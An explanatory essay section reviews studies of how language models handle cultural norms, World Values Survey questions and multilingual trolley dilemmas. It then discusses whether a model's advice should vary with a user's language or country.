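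In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested what models do when a person's preference conflicts with a local custom. In one scenario, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The model had to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. The researchers varied who held the preference and the people's country, age and gender. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. Mistral 7B almost always followed the custom, even when both the guest and the host preferred to ignore it.

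A country label can suggest what a host probably expects, but it becomes much less relevant once the host has said something different, and it is a clear mistake to keep relying on it then. Borah and colleagues found that the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South and East Asian or Middle Eastern ones. This loosely matches theories about which societies enforce norms strictly, but the researchers warn that it may also come from stereotypes in the training data.

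They also surveyed people in five countries. For these participants too, the country where a scenario took place was the main influence on whether they followed the custom. But participants agreed with each other least when they judged their own country. This may be because they knew more about the exceptions to a local custom, while outsiders knew little besides the custom itself. The models often matched the majority's choice but poorly predicted people's disagreement and uncertainty, with correlations of at most 0.24.

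Wu and Bodhwani conclude that demographic labels are best for deciding whose answers to collect and for checking results, and shouldn't be used to assume that a group has one typical view. To learn what a particular person thinks, a developer will usually get more from a few of that person's earlier judgements than from demographic labels. Two groups can also have similar averages and still disagree, as the different objections within Kaleido's annotator study illustrate.

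### Claude and the World Values Survey

A chatbot's answers also reflect particular values when nobody asks it to represent a group. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to evaluate and revise its own answers. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared the answers of Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, with World Values Survey data from 90 countries. Pourdavood chose 55 questions on which countries disagree strongly, about subjects such as religion, gender and political authority, and asked the model each one five times.

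Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, Claude rated homosexuality 10 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), while the highest national average was 9.02.

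Many individuals hold the positions that Pourdavood describes as held by no human population, though the description is true of national averages. For a country to average 9.02, at least half of its people must answer 9 or 10, and everyone who answers 10 is above every national average. Claude's answers are consistently at one end of the scale, which makes them a poor substitute for a population's, but the result doesn't show that they would be unusual for a person. It also doesn't establish that the constitution is responsible, because Pourdavood tested only Claude models, and other parts of their training may have had the same effect.

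A second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Pourdavood turned the survey questions into requests to Claude for advice, such as one from a parent whose son has just come out as gay, and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. A separate instance of the same model then placed each reply on the survey's scale. For the 11 countries with survey data, the added sentence changed a reply's position in only 138 of 545 comparisons, and 60% of those changes were towards the country's actual average. Claude left the matter to the user's own culture or values in 3.5% of all replies.

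How firmly Claude gave advice depended much more on the subject. It gave a clear recommendation in 80% of its replies on gender and family, compared with 13% on whether acts such as abortion and euthanasia can be justified.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the user wants. If a researcher asks what people in Egypt think about homosexuality, an answer that hardly differs from the one for Sweden is wrong. But a parent in Egypt who asks how to treat a gay son has not asked for the majority's opinion, and may be asking because they doubt it. One sentence about where the user lives gives a model little reason to change its values, although it should prompt the model to consider what could happen to the son if other people found out.

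### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Users don't always say where they live, but every written request is in some language. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated driverless-car dilemmas based on the Moral Machine into 107 languages. They put them to 19 models and compared the results with about 40 million human choices. For each model they measured six preferences, including how often it spared the young over the elderly, women over men, and people over pets. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six shares, *m<sub>i</sub>*, and people's, *h<sub>i</sub>*:

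√(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*m<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>i</sub>*)²).

The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45, and lower is better. A model that was off by 24 percentage points on every preference would score 0.6. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o mini did worst, mainly because it tended to make the same choice every time where people's choices were mixed.

Less widely spoken languages did not generally get worse results. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.59 in Catalan. Most models showed no significant correlation between the score and a language's number of speakers. The comparison is rough because the human choices are recorded by country, so the researchers had to match languages to countries using numbers of speakers. They also couldn't distinguish the Spanish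 of Spain from that of Mexico.

The models' preferences changed with the language, but this is not evidence that they followed the speakers' values. When the researchers grouped languages by how similar Llama 3.1 70B's preferences were in them, English, Finnish and Chinese were in one group, and Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur in another. The first group shares no obvious moral tradition. Some of the variation may come from the wording of the machine translations. In a test of two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, at least four of five paraphrases led to the same choice for only 75.9% of the dilemmas.

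The effect of language can also differ by subject. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Cultural Diversity* (2026) found that models' judgements about public and social order shifted in consistent directions, particularly outside Western cultural zones, while their judgements about political violence became more scattered. If the effects of language vary like this, a developer can't correct for them with a single adjustment.

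### Whether values should vary by language

One reason to fit a model to local norms is that the same act can mean different things in different places. Borah and colleagues give the example of someone who values honesty and wonders whether to correct a coworker publicly in a place where people prefer indirect feedback. Dolan describes a mental health chatbot that puts personal boundaries ahead of family loyalty, which could conflict with the values of many users in East Asia. Where people take blunt criticism from a child as an insult, being frank about the memoir would hurt the father more. If a model gives everyone the same advice, that advice will suit some customs better than others, so the model isn't neutral between these places.

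The case for consistency is clearest for someone who speaks two languages. Suppose the daughter describes her lie in Hindi one day and in English the next. Her father, his memoir and his plans are the same, so it would be strange if the lie were acceptable in one language and wrong in the other. Anthropic found that Claude was warmer in Hindi and more rigorous in English, and such differences in tone could have a similar effect. Language is also a poor guide to a user's culture. English is widely used in Nigeria, India and the United States, and emigrants may write in their first language about a dispute in their new country.

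Adapting a model to local values can also harm people who disagree with the majority around them. If a woman asks in Arabic how to refuse an arranged marriage, a model that gives more weight to obedience because she wrote in Arabic would serve her badly. She may have turned to a chatbot because her relatives already tell her to obey. A developer who wanted to follow local values would also have to decide whose values to follow, since the government, the majority and the young may disagree.

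The two positions are compatible when the difference comes from circumstances. Wherever the daughter lives, a model can advise her not to humiliate her father, and still suggest different words where direct criticism is more hurtful. It can also account for local laws and risks. The conflict is harder to resolve when the values themselves differ, for example over whether an adult daughter owes her father obedience. A user who believes she does can say so, and a steerable model should then be able to reason from that view. The language of the request alone isn't enough reason to assume that the user holds it.

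A developer can test for this by varying the language and the stated country separately. The model would first answer the daughter's question in Hindi and in English, with both versions saying that she and her father live in Delhi. It would then answer in English twice, once with the family in Delhi and once with them in Toronto. If the verdict changes in the first comparison, the likely causes are the translation or the model's training in one of the languages, because the facts are identical. A change in the second comparison may be justified, but only if the model can identify a relevant difference between life in the two cities.
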